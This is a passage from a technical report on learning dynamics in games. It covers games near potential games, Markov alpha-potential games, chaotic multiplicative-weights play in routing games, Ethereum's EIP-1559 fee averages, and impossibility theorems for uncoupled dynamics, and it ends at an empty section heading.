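The prisoner's dilemma in Kianercy and Galstyan's paper is a potential game. Its potential φ can be 0 at mutual cooperation, 1 when one player defects and 3 at mutual defection. The first player to defect gains 1 and the second gains 2, which equal the increases in φ. When players in a potential game take turns making changes that raise their own payoffs, each change also raises φ. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so the changes must stop at a profile where no player can gain by changing alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. The negative of φ is a Lyapunov function.

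Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that a game has a potential exactly when the gains to the players who switch sum to zero around every closed path, a series of one-player changes that returns to its starting profile. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, the switching player gains 2 at each of the four steps in the cycle. The gains sum to 8, so the game has no potential.

### How far a game is from a potential game

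Candogan and colleagues measure the distance between two games by their maximum pairwise difference. Take any profile p and let any one player m switch to another action, which gives a profile q. Compare what the switch gains in one game with what it gains in the other. The largest discrepancy is the distance:

d(G, Ĝ) = max | [u_m(q) − u_m(p)] − [û_m(q) − û_m(p)] |

The measure compares gains rather than payoffs because players respond to gains. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves every gain unchanged, so the distance between the old and new games is zero. Hussain and colleagues' 2023 theorem uses the same distance for games near a network zero-sum game.

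Convex optimisation finds the potential game nearest to a given one. The unknowns are the payoffs û of the candidate game and its potential φ. Requiring φ to match every gain gives a set of linear equations. The quantity to minimise is the largest of finitely many absolute values of linear expressions, so it is convex. Every local minimum of a convex problem is global, so a standard solver can find the minimum, δ.

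For a two-by-two game, δ can be computed by hand. The game's only closed path is the loop through its four profiles, so the nearest potential game spreads the correction evenly over the four steps, and δ is a quarter of the absolute value of the sum of the gains around the loop. In matching pennies the gains sum to 8, so δ is 2. Candogan and colleagues illustrate the method with a game whose gains are 6, 4, −8 and 6, which also sum to 8, so δ is again 2. Players who keep improving their payoffs reach the only equilibrium of this second game, but they cycle forever in matching pennies. So δ limits how badly play can behave but doesn't determine whether it converges.

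### Why a small payoff change does limited damage

The underlying argument applies to any learning rule with a Lyapunov function L that falls at a known rate. Suppose that in the original game L falls at a rate of at least g(x) when play is at x, and that g is zero only at equilibria. Now change the payoffs so that no player's gain from a deviation moves by more than δ. If this can slow the fall of L by at most cδ, for some constant c, then in the new game

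dL/dt ≤ −g(x) + cδ

L still falls wherever g(x) is larger than cδ. It can't fall forever, because it has a minimum, so play keeps returning to the region where g(x) is at most cδ, or to within any small margin of it. Play may leave this region, but L falls whenever play is outside it, so play ends up among the points where L is at most its highest value in the region.

The set that play stays in can thus be larger than the region it keeps returning to. The argument does not restrict how play moves within that set, so the motion could be a cycle or chaos. As δ goes to zero, the region where g(x) is at most cδ shrinks onto the equilibria.

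### Better responses, and a cycle from one small payoff

In better-response play, one randomly chosen player at a time moves to an action that improves their payoff, if there is one. Candogan and colleagues prove that in a game with h strategy profiles, at distance δ from a potential game, play with probability one enters the set of δh-approximate equilibria in finite time and never leaves it.

For better responses, the proof adds up gains around a loop. Play that never stops must eventually keep revisiting the same profiles. Suppose a player at one of these profiles can gain an amount a. Play that takes this step later returns to the same profile, closing a loop of at most h steps. Every step in the loop is a gain, so the gains sum to at least a. In the nearest potential game, the gains around the same loop sum to zero, and each step's gain differs between the two games by at most δ. Hence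 a is at most δh.

An example from the same paper appears to contradict the theorem. The row player's payoff comes first, and θ is a small positive number:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

Better responses in this game end at (B, B), the only Nash equilibrium. With −θ in place of θ, they cycle forever. The row player gains θ by moving from (B, B) to (A, B), the column player gains 1 by moving to (A, A), the row player gains 1 by moving to (B, A), and the column player gains 2 by moving back to (B, B). Play keeps returning to (B, A), where the column player can gain 2, but one step later it reaches (B, B), where neither player can gain more than θ.

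The gains around this cycle sum to 4 + θ. In a potential game they would sum to zero, so δ is 1 + θ/4 and the theorem guarantees only that play ends where nobody can gain more than 4 + θ. With the original θ, the sum is 4 − θ and δ is 1 − θ/4. The two games are within 2θ of each other, but both are about 1 away from the nearest potential game, so the theorem doesn't imply that they behave alike. The largest gain available along the path is 2 in the cycling game and zero at the end of the converging one. The theorem's bound is about 4 in both games, which rules out no profile because none offers a gain above 2.

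The converging game does have a weaker kind of potential, a function that rises with every improvement but not by the same amount. This potential makes better responses stop, but a payoff change of 2θ removes it. Being close to a game with this weaker potential therefore guarantees nothing about better responses. Candogan and colleagues also point out that finding the closest such game is not a convex problem.

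The guarantee is uninformative in every two-by-two game. Either better responses stop at an equilibrium, or they cycle through all four profiles, and then δh equals the sum of the gains, which is at least as large as the biggest one. The guarantee can be informative in larger games. Take matching pennies with payoffs of ±0.01, and give each player a third action that loses its user 10 and makes the other player's payoff independent of the coins. Setting the ±0.01 payoffs to zero gives a potential game at distance 0.02. With nine profiles, the guarantee is that play ends up where nobody can gain more than 0.18 by switching, which excludes the third action. However, the largest gain on the cycle is only 0.02. The factor h is the number of all profiles rather than the length of the cycle, and it grows exponentially with the number of players.

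### Logit response and the share of time at each profile

Logit response adds exploration. One randomly chosen player at a time draws an action by the softmax rule from its payoffs against the others' current actions, with exploration rate T. Play jumps between pure profiles forever, and what settles is the share of time it spends at each, called the stationary distribution. In a potential game, the share of profile p is proportional to exp(φ(p)/T), so play favours profiles with a high potential. Candogan and colleagues prove that in a game at distance δ, each share differs from this formula by at most

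(eˣ − 1)/(eˣ + 1), where x = 2δ(h − 1)/T

which is never more than δ(h − 1)/T. A change of δ in the gains multiplies or divides each probability of moving from one profile to another by at most exp(2δ/T). A standard theorem on random processes expresses every share through products of h − 1 such probabilities, so the error compounds h − 1 times.

The same bound holds for any two games, whether or not either has a potential. The games with θ and −θ are 2θ apart, so at θ = 0.01 and T = 1 the share of time spent at each profile differs by at most 0.06 between them. When exploration is large compared with θ, the abrupt change seen under better responses disappears. As T falls well below θ, the difference between the games returns. The players then spend nearly all their time at (B, B) in the converging game and, if both are equally likely to move, a quarter of their time at each profile in the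 cycling game.

Candogan and colleagues show that as exploration T goes to zero, every profile that keeps a positive share of play is a 4δh-approximate equilibrium, a guarantee four times looser than the one for better responses. At any positive T, play visits every profile from time to time, so the result limits how often play is far from equilibrium, which is a weaker claim than approximate convergence.

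### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, the general argument applies to the frequencies of past actions. Suppose that after t rounds these frequencies are not an ε-approximate equilibrium. Each player's best reply then moves the player's own frequencies by a step of about 1/(t + 1). At least one player expects a gain of ε, nobody expects a loss, and each gain differs from the change in potential by at most δ. With M players, the potential of the nearest potential game therefore rises by at least

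(ε − Mδ)/(t + 1)

apart from an error of order 1/t². The steps shrink, but their sum is infinite and the potential is bounded, so the frequencies must keep returning to the neighbourhood of the Mδ-approximate equilibria. In the long run they stay where the potential is at least as high as its lowest value among those approximate equilibria. This guarantee depends on the number of players rather than on the much larger number of profiles.

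The region can still be large when a game has several equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, two players earn 3 and 2 if both choose O, 2 and 3 if both choose F, and nothing if their choices differ. This is an exact potential game, so δ is zero. Monderer and Shapley proved that the frequencies in such games converge to the set of equilibria. The potential is 3 at each of the two pure equilibria and 1.8 at the mixed one, so the region includes every pair of mixed strategies with a potential of at least 1.8, which is 48% of all pairs.

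Candogan and colleagues improve on this for games with finitely many equilibria and a small enough δ. The approximate equilibria then form separate small islands, one around each exact equilibrium. A path from one island to another raises the potential by more than the potential varies within an island, so the path can't return to an island it has left for another. Eventually the frequencies visit only one island, and they stay within a distance of its equilibrium of

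4 f(Mδ) M L/ε + f(Mδ + ε)

Here L limits how steeply the potential changes, ε is any sufficiently small positive number, and f(α) is the largest distance from an α-approximate equilibrium to the nearest exact one, so f converts a statement about payoffs into one about strategies. The radius goes to zero with δ if ε shrinks slowly enough, but the proof requires δ to be very small, below 0.001 for payoffs close to those of the battle of the sexes. The theorem concerns how often each action was played over all past rounds, so the actions themselves may keep changing.

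Another of their examples, a variation on Shapley's game, falls outside this range. If a tie pays both players 1 instead of nothing, fictitious play that starts from a pure profile converges to a pure equilibrium. If a tie pays 1 − θ, the only equilibrium is an even mix of the actions, and the frequencies oscillate much as they do in the original game. Both versions are at least 3/4 away from any potential game.

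### Games with changing states

In a Markov game, players also influence a changing state, such as the congestion on a road. The state and the actions determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives a player's action probabilities in every state, and its value is the expected sum of future payoffs, discounted by a factor γ per round.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, extend the maximum pairwise difference from actions to policies. They compare the change in a function Φ of the state and all the policies with the change in a player's value when only that player switches policy. α is the smallest worst-case difference between these two changes that any Φ in a broad class achieves. In a game without states, α corresponds to δ, and *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) uses it this way to measure how far a game is from an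 exact potential game.

Guo and colleagues prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such an α, and a function that attains it. This alone shows little, since the zero function already gives a finite discrepancy. The size of α is what matters, because any policy profile whose Φ is within ε of the maximum in every state is an (α + ε)-approximate equilibrium. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) points out that this reduces the search for an approximate equilibrium to maximising one function.

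Finding α is harder than finding δ. There are infinitely many policies and each adds a constraint, so the optimisation problem has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many linear constraints. Guo and colleagues solve a restricted version that gives an upper bound on α, and they derive formulas for two kinds of game. If each state is a congestion game, where players' payoffs depend on how many others use the same resource, and the next state responds smoothly to total use, the bound falls as the number of players grows. If all players share a common payoff and each also has a private payoff of at most b in size, then

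α ≤ 2b/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the formula gives 20,000b. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 per round, no change of policy can gain more than 100, so the formula is informative only if b is below 0.005. In a three-player example with b = 0.1, the numerical estimate of α grew much more slowly with γ than the formula does.

Guo and colleagues then analyse learning by gradient ascent, in which each player shifts probability towards actions with a higher long-run value. They bound the Nash regret, which is the largest gain any player could get by deviating, averaged over the steps of learning. For N players after K steps, one of their bounds is proportional to

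(C/K + N²α)^(1/4)

where C limits how much Φ varies. The part with K disappears over time, but the part with α stays, and the fourth root makes it large. With two players and α = 0.0001 it is 0.14, before multiplication by other constants that include (1 − γ)^(−9/4), or about 178 at γ = 0.9. A second bound has a square root instead, but larger constants. Observed regret in their simulations was far below the bound, and they name its looseness as a main limitation. A small Nash regret also shows only that some policy along the way was close to equilibrium.

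### From average guarantees to a region around equilibrium

Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, prove that the policies themselves end up in a region, as approximate convergence requires. They needed a different measure of closeness. In a one-shot game, a player who moves 1% of probability to another action gains 1% of what a full switch would gain, and the error from δ shrinks in proportion. A policy in a Markov game also changes which states come next, so its value doesn't scale this way, and an error of α could outweigh the gain from a small step. They therefore require the discrepancy between Φ and the player's value to be at most κ times the size of the policy change. This limits the error in the slope of Φ, which a learner taking small steps follows.

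The learning rule comes from *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2022), which covers exact potential games. Each player sees the state and their own payoff but not the other players' policies or payoffs. Players update their estimates of each action's long-run value quickly, and move their policies more slowly towards the action that currently looks best. They also pick a random action with a small fixed probability. If every state can be reached from every other and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates, Φ rises whenever the policies are not a Z(κ + λ)-approximate equilibrium, where λ allows for the random actions. By the same reasoning as for fictitious play, the policies converge with probability one to the set where Φ is at least its lowest value among those approximate equilibria. If the game has finitely many equilibria and κ + λ is small enough, the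 policies end up near a single equilibrium.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Z is also large, and grows with the square of the number of players and the square root of the number of states. In the paper's experiment, with four travellers, two roads and four states, Z is at least 45/(1 − γ).

The travellers in that experiment earn a common reward plus a private one, whose weight is up to 10 in the mildest setting and up to 1,000 in the most extreme. In the mildest setting, with 5% random actions, the gain from deviating fell close to zero. The gain grew with the weight on private rewards and with the share of random actions, as the theorem would suggest. Maheshwari and colleagues infer from the near-zero gain that κ is very small in this game, but they don't report its value. This is plausible because the private reward is a congestion payoff, and one-shot congestion games are exact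 potential games.

Later work applies the same idea to other settings. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses players who minimise costs by all following their own gradients at once in continuous time, assuming Φ is convex. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), players see only part of the state. Treating recent observations as the state gives an approximate game with a near-potential structure.

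The newest result, Etesami (2026), *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, bounds the Nash regret of players who see only the state and their own realised costs. The bound has fixed terms for α, for bias in the players' estimates and for the influence of one player's action on the next state, plus a term that shrinks with the number of steps K. When players hold their policies fixed while collecting each batch of data, the shrinking term falls roughly as K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. When they update after every round in a single run, it falls roughly as K^(−2/15), and halving it takes about 180 times as many.

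Earlier bounds, including Guo and colleagues', contain a factor that can grow with the number of states, and Etesami's bounds remove it. For games in which Φ is itself the long-run value of some one-round function, α is added to the bound instead of appearing under a root, so an α of 0.0001 adds only 0.0001.

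## Chaotic play whose average is the equilibrium, from 2017

Congestion games, such as those in which players choose between roads that slow down as more players use them, are exact potential games, so the guarantees for games close to a potential game apply to them with δ = 0. But those guarantees cover players who move one at a time, or in steps that are small or shrinking. From 2017, researchers studied congestion games in which all players update simultaneously using multiplicative weights update (MWU), with a step that never shrinks. Play can then cycle or become chaotic, but in many of these games the average of play is exactly the equilibrium.

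### Two players who overshoot together

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* gives the first proof. Its simplest game has two players and two identical roads, and each road's cost is half the number of players on it. If both players choose road 1 with probability x, a player's expected cost is (1 + x)/2 on road 1 and (2 − x)/2 on road 2, so road 1's is higher by x − ½. The players multiply each road's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the road's cost, with ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰. This step is so large that a road with cost 1 keeps only about 1/22,000 of its probability before rescaling.

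When both players start from the same probabilities, other than 50/50, play almost always approaches a two-round cycle. Both players probably take road 1, find it congested, and move most of their probability to road 2, which then becomes congested. Each shift would reduce a player's delay if the other player kept the same probabilities. With two unequal roads, the same rule can produce Li–Yorke chaos.

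The linear form of MWU avoids the problem by multiplying each probability by 1 − ε × cost instead. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that this form converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game, from any starting point that gives every action a positive probability. The step size ε can stay fixed as long as 1 − ε × cost is always positive. They show that the expected potential falls in every round until the probabilities stop changing. If both players choose road 1 with probability 85.5% and ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, the linear rule moves that probability to about 50.01% in one round, while the exponential rule moves it to 14.5%.

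### The two-route map

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, replaced the two players with a large population of travellers, each too small to affect costs alone. Total traffic is N, and a share x takes route 1. The routes cost αNx and βN(1 − x), with α + β = 1, so route 1 costs N(x − β) more than route 2. The costs are equal at x = β, which is the equilibrium share, written b from here on. MWU changes the log-odds of route 1 in proportion to the cost gap:

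ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(x − b), where a = N ln(1/(1 − ε))

Solving for the next share x′ gives the two-route map:

f(x) = x / ( x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)) )

The number a combines traffic and step size, so heavier traffic has the same effect as a larger step. The game with two players and two identical roads follows the same map, with a = 10 and b = ½, when both players start with the same strategy.

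To see when the equilibrium is stable, suppose the share is a small distance u above b. In log-odds this is a distance of u/(b(1 − b)), and the update subtracts au. Converting back, the next distance from b is

u × (1 − ab(1 − b))

If ab(1 − b) is between 1 and 2, the share jumps across b but lands closer to it. Above 2, it lands further away, so the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for b = 0.5 and about 9.5 for b = 0.7. With a small step, the equilibrium still becomes unstable, but at a larger N. For ε = 0.01, this happens in the symmetric game once N passes about 796.

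For b = ½, Chotibut and colleagues prove that play converges to 50/50 from every start between 0 and 1 when a is at most 8. Above 8, almost every start leads to an alternation between a share σ and 1 − σ. The value of σ solves ln(σ/(1 − σ)) = (a/2)(σ − ½), and the other columns follow from it:

| a | Share on route 1 in the long run | Average regret per round | Average cost, relative to equilibrium |
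|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 22.4% and 77.6% in turn | 0.076 N | 1.30 |
| 10 | 14.5% and 85.5% in turn | 0.126 N | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.7% and 99.3% in turn | 0.243 N | 1.97 |

At a = 10, a traveller's average cost is 0.376N per round. Always taking either route would have cost 0.25N, so the regret is 0.126N. In any single round, the gain from switching to the lower-cost route is larger, about 0.304N. The average share is exactly 50%, but no round is close to an equilibrium.

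The symmetric game has no chaos, only this alternation. For any other b, Chotibut and colleagues prove that there is a path of period three, and therefore Li–Yorke chaos, when a is large enough. In their simulations with b = 0.7, the share settles when a is small. As a increases, the share starts to alternate between two values, then to repeat every four rounds, and then to move chaotically.

Further increases in a can make typical play regular again. Bielawski and colleagues cite a result that if the equilibrium share b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, play from almost every starting point settles into a cycle of n rounds. With b = 2/5, nearly all the traffic then takes route 1 in two of every five rounds. The map is still Li–Yorke chaotic at these values of a, but a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of producing chaotic play.

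Play also converges approximately, in the sense used throughout this report. When a exceeds 1/(b(1 − b)), there is an interval around b that every path starting inside (0, 1) enters and never leaves. Chotibut and colleagues give formulas for its endpoints. At a = 10 and b = ½, the interval runs from 14.1% to 85.9%, only slightly wider than the cycle. At a = 20, it runs from 0.2% to 99.8%, which is almost the whole range.

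### Why the average is the equilibrium

The log-odds equation explains the average in a few lines. Add it up over T rounds and all the intermediate log-odds cancel, which leaves

average of (x − b) = (log-odds at the start − log-odds at the end) / (aT)

The log-odds stay bounded because each update pushes the share towards b by a limited amount. The right-hand side therefore shrinks like 1/T, so the average share converges to b. If a = 10, b = ½ and the first share is 60%, the average over 100 rounds is within 0.0054 of one half. The argument doesn't depend on how the share moves between the start and the end, so it covers both periodic and chaotic play. The average multiplier in the two-bidder auction example stayed at 2 for the same reason.

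The argument fails if the log-odds grow without limit, as can happen in games like Shapley's, where play spirals out towards the edge of the strategy space. The sum also shows only that the cost gap averages to zero. Here that puts the average share at b because the gap, N(x − b), is linear in the share x.

In matching pennies, vanishing regret made average play converge to the equilibrium. In the two-route game, average play can reach the equilibrium while regret stays large. Chotibut and colleagues prove that average regret per round tends to N times the average of (x − b)², whenever that average has a limit. Regret therefore directly measures how far play strays from equilibrium, and the average share gives no information about that distance.

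### Long-run averages of other quantities

Travellers care about costs at least as much as about shares. Bielawski and colleagues analyse quantities such as cost using ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that change over time. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over shares that one round of learning leaves unchanged. It is natural if it gives the long-run frequencies along the paths from a set of starting shares that a random draw has a positive chance of hitting. For the cycle at a = 10 and b = ½, the natural measure puts half its weight on a share of 14.5% and half on 85.5%. For chaotic play, it can be a smooth density, which gives the fraction of rounds that the share spends in any interval.

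Bielawski and colleagues prove that when the average share converges to b from almost every start, as it does here, any linear function of the share has a long-run average equal to its equilibrium value. The average of a convex function, whose graph curves upwards, is never below the function's value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so its long-run average is at least as high as its equilibrium value. The result covers every invariant measure that gives no weight to the extreme shares, 0 and 1.

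Each route's cost is linear in the share of travellers using it, so its average over time equals its equilibrium cost. The total cost, N²(αx² + β(1 − x)²), is convex in x because a route carries more travellers when it is congested. The term (x − b)², which determines regret, is also convex. Fluctuating play therefore leaves each route's average cost unchanged but raises the average cost per traveller.

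The theorem gives the direction of the difference but not its size, which depends on the measure and sometimes on where play starts. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, Bielawski and colleagues find two attracting paths, one repeating every four rounds and the other every six. Iterating the map gives an average share of 38.68% on both. On the four-round path, regret is about 0.163N per round and the average cost is 69% above equilibrium. On the six-round path, regret is about 0.177N per round and the average cost is 75% above equilibrium. Someone who knows the game and the learning rule but not the starting point could therefore predict the average share exactly but the average cost only roughly.

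Proving that a smooth density exists at a particular a and b is harder. Bielawski and colleagues locate one case, near a = 31.05 and b = 0.375, by finding where the paths of the map's turning points land on the equilibrium. They support this result with a topological argument, but that argument relies on computer-drawn graphs.

### Low regret with chaotic play

Low regret doesn't by itself rule out bad play, although reassuring averages like these often lead people to treat it as evidence of sensible play. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons not to. It constructs congestion games, with matching learning rules, in which every player's regret vanishes at the fastest possible rate while every player uses a strictly dominated action in every round, meaning one that some other action beats whatever the opponents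 do. The rules are artificial, since players follow a fixed schedule and switch to ordinary learning only if the observed costs depart from it.

Swap regret is a stricter test. It measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played it. If every player's swap regret per round goes to zero, the frequencies of joint play approach a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over action profiles in which a player who learns only their own part has no reason to deviate from it. A correlated equilibrium rules out dominated actions.

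Piliouras and colleagues show that chaotic play can pass even this test. In their game, six players with two actions each learn by the replicator dynamics. A player's total ordinary regret never exceeds the KL divergence between the best fixed action and the player's starting strategy, which is ln 2 for a 50/50 start. With two actions, the only swaps are always playing one action, always playing the other, and exchanging the two. Exchanging them gains at most the sum of what the two fixed actions gain. Total swap regret from a 50/50 start is therefore at most 2 ln 2, however long play continues, and average swap regret falls like 1/T.

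The chaotic example starts from a known chaotic system of three populations in which each population also interacts with itself. Each population is given a twin and plays against the twin instead. Twins that start with identical strategies stay identical, so the original chaotic motion continues. The largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.049, and it stayed positive in 274 of 288 games made by slightly changing one or two coefficients. Each player's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium, but the joint frequencies do not, because the players' fluctuations are correlated.

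This chaos requires twins to match exactly, which has probability zero under a random start. In ten simulated runs with differences of about 10⁻⁵ between twins, play followed the chaotic path for a while and then left it. Four of the six players ended up with pure strategies and the other two kept cycling. Which players cycled depended on the initial difference. The example shows that low swap regret and chaos are compatible, but typical starts in this game lead to cycles.

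### When costs are not linear

Another example from Piliouras and colleagues shows what happens to the average share when the cost gap is not linear in the share. Route 2 always costs 2/3. Route 1 costs 2x/3 when its share x is at most 0.7, and about 5x − 3.03 above that, so the costs are equal at x = 0.74. The population uses gradient descent with a step of 1, so each round it subtracts the cost gap from x.

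When route 1's share is 0.1, it costs 0.6 less than the other route, and its share rises to 0.7. At 0.7 it costs 0.2 less, and the share rises to 0.9. At 0.9 it costs 0.8 more, and the share falls back to 0.1. The three cost gaps add up to zero, as the cancellation argument requires, but the average share is about 0.57, well below the equilibrium of 0.74. Because the path has period three, the map is Li–Yorke chaotic.

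Paths that start close to this cycle drift away from it, so a typical start does not produce an average of 0.57. The typical average can be computed exactly because the map consists of two straight pieces. Almost every path spends 3/7 of its rounds spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.7, and 4/7 spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. This distribution is the natural invariant measure, and its average share is 22/35, or about 0.63. When route 1's cost is convex and the other route's cost is constant, the average share is never above equilibrium. Route 1's average cost equals 2/3, so by convexity its cost at the average share is at most 2/3.

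Steeper costs also make the cycling more expensive. Piliouras and colleagues take two identical routes whose cost is the traffic raised to the power p, with MWU. The average share stays at 50% by symmetry. They define a as N^p ln(1/(1 − ε)) and show that the equilibrium is stable against small disturbances when

a < 2^(p+1)/p

(For p = 1 this gives 4 instead of 8, because each cost here is twice as large as in the earlier version.) Above the threshold, play from almost every starting point ends up alternating between σ and 1 − σ. As a grows, nearly all the traffic switches routes at each step. Each agent's cost is then close to N^p instead of (N/2)^p, so the average cost approaches 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times for p = 4.

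The usual measure of the harm from selfish routing is the price of anarchy, the ratio of total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. It grows only about as fast as p/ln p for costs of this kind, and it is 1 in this symmetric example. But a bound on the cost of equilibria does not limit the cost of play that stays away from them.

For steep costs, even staying below the threshold may not be enough. Their formula for the cycle is

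a = 2 ln((1 − σ)/σ) / ((1 − σ)^p − σ^p)

Setting p = 4 and σ = 0.05 gives a = 7.23, which is below the threshold of 8, and the slope of the map shows that the cycle between 5% and 95% attracts nearby paths. A population that starts close to 50% therefore settles at 50%, while one that starts near 5% keeps alternating, at about 12 times the optimal cost.

### Are small enough steps the answer?

All of this instability comes from steps that are too large for the amount of traffic, so an obvious remedy is to make them smaller. In the linear game, play converges for any a below 2/(b(1 − b)). Regret guarantees for MWU normally assume a shrinking step too. Memory loss may also stabilize play, at least in some games.

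Chotibut and colleagues point out that shrinking the steps may take a very long time to help. If the step in round n is proportional to 1/√n, then so is a. A symmetric two-route game that starts at a = 800 doesn't get down to 8 until round 10,000. If traffic also grows as √n, a never falls and the instability lasts forever.

Piliouras and colleagues calculate that, in their game with costs of degree p, convergence near the equilibrium is fastest when the step size ε is about 2^p/(pN^p). They argue that independent travellers would need to know the total traffic and the degree of the cost function to find this value, and that selfish agents reacting to their own delays have no reason to coordinate on it. They add that the cautious steps in standard theory are slow. With m routes and steps that shrink as 1/√t, the number of rounds before the guarantees become meaningful grows at least as fast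 as m^(2p), which is of the order of 10⁸ for ten routes and p = 4.

Setting the step too large is riskier than setting it too small. The fastest step puts a at half its threshold value. Since a is proportional to N^p, the equilibrium becomes unstable once traffic exceeds 2^(1/p) times the expected level, which is double the expected traffic for p = 1 but only 19% more for p = 4. Too small a step only slows convergence. At a tenth of the fastest step, a population near equilibrium still closes 10% of the remaining gap in each round. The reply about small steps therefore works well when costs rise gently and someone can cap traffic. It is much weaker for steep costs and unpredictable demand, the case that Piliouras and colleagues stress.

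### Ethereum's transaction fees

The cancellation argument fixes the average of whatever quantity drives the update, so a designer who can choose the update rule can choose which average to control. Ethereum, a blockchain that records transactions in successive blocks, adjusts its fees in this way. Since 2021 each user has paid a base fee that the protocol resets after every block, under a rule called EIP-1559. If g is the size of the latest block and T is the target size, which is half the maximum, then

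new fee = old fee × (1 + d (g − T)/T)

The parameter d is 0.125, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. At the market-clearing fee, demand fills blocks exactly to the target. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) showed that the fee can settle or become chaotic, depending on d. In *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) asked whether blocks still hit the target on average.

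The long-run average block size provably lies between the target T and about 1.0627 T. The logarithm of the fee stays bounded, so its changes must average to zero. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875 ≈ 0.984, so there must be slightly more full blocks than empty ones to keep the fee from drifting down. If every block is either full or empty, 53.1% must be full, which gives the upper bound. If every block is exactly on target, the average is T. All other cases fall between these two. The proof's only assumption about demand is that the market-clearing fee stays within fixed limits.

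An exponential version of the rule multiplies the fee by (1 + d) raised to the power (g − T)/T. The effects of a full block and an empty one on the fee then cancel exactly, and Leonardos and colleagues prove that the average of g is exactly T even if the fee never settles. Ethereum used the linear version because it needs only whole-number arithmetic.

The same rule also keeps the fee close to its market-clearing level. The fee rises when it is below that level and falls when it is above, by at most 12.5% per block, so once it has reached or crossed the level, it stays within 12.5% of it. In one set of simulations with constant demand, the fee converged for d below about 0.08 and alternated between two values for d between about 0.1 and 0.3, a range that includes Ethereum's setting. Outside these ranges it was mostly chaotic. When the fee alternated, it stayed near its equilibrium, but blocks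 switched between full and almost empty, as far from their equilibrium size as they could be.

Ethereum's actual block sizes fit the bounds. Before September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a new method of adding blocks, called proof-of-stake, the average block was about 102.9% of the target. This average was stable across batches of 5,000 blocks, even as the base fee fell from around 100 gwei (billionths of Ethereum's currency unit) in January 2022 to around 10 in August. After the switch, the average fell to about 102.0%, based on at most three months of data. Leonardos and colleagues suggest that the new fixed interval between blocks made block sizes more regular, or that shorter intervals reduced congestion, but they did not test either explanation.

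The size of the overshoot roughly indicates how much individual blocks varied. For small d, the average overshoot is about d/2 times the average squared deviation from the target, with deviations measured as a fraction of the target. An overshoot of 2.9% therefore implies a typical deviation of about two thirds of the target, and 2.0% implies a little over half. But random swings in demand would produce the same overshoot as chaos in the fee, so the historical averages support the bounds but don't show that the fee was chaotic.

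## Impossibility theorems for exact and approximate equilibrium, 2003 to 2026

The guarantees for games near a potential game and the exact averages in the two-route game depend on the structure of those games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no learning rule in a very broad class reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

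A learning rule is uncoupled if how a player changes strategy depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Multiplicative weights update, the replicator dynamics, Q-learning and fictitious play are all uncoupled. Without this restriction, reaching equilibrium can be trivial. If a game has a single equilibrium, the players can move towards it, but they need everyone's payoffs to find it.

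Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers smooth rules in continuous time whose only state is the current strategies. They count such a rule as convergent if play always reaches the equilibrium and small disturbances there die out exponentially. Unlike earlier impossibility results, theirs doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

One of the two proofs in "Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" (2003) uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player has two actions and earns 1 for choosing differently from the next player in a circle, and 0 for matching. The only equilibrium has all three players at 50/50. If player 3 earns 1.04 for one of the two ways of mismatching player 1, player 3 is indifferent only when player 1 chooses the first action about 51% of the time, so the equilibrium moves to 51%, 50% and 50%.

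A convergent rule must stay at the new equilibrium. Because player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, an uncoupled rule must also keep player 1 still at 51%, 50% and 50% in Jordan's original game. The same argument applies if player 1's probability is 49%, 52% or any other nearby value. Player 1's own deviation therefore has no effect on how player 1 moves close to the original equilibrium, and by symmetry the same is true of players 2 and 3.

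Stability depends on the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each player's strategy affects how fast every player's strategy changes. Small disturbances die out exponentially only if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the players' responses to their own deviations. These are all zero, so the eigenvalues can't all have negative real parts. Under the replicator dynamics, for example, almost any small deviation from 50/50 in Jordan's game spirals outwards and grows about 38-fold with each revolution.

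The proof reaches its contradiction using only games arbitrarily close to Jordan's. The argument doesn't extend to families such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player's payoffs determine the other's, and Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in some of them. Uncoupled rules can always reach correlated equilibria. The proof covers only play near the equilibrium, so it doesn't show how far away play ends up.

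### A ring of equilibria

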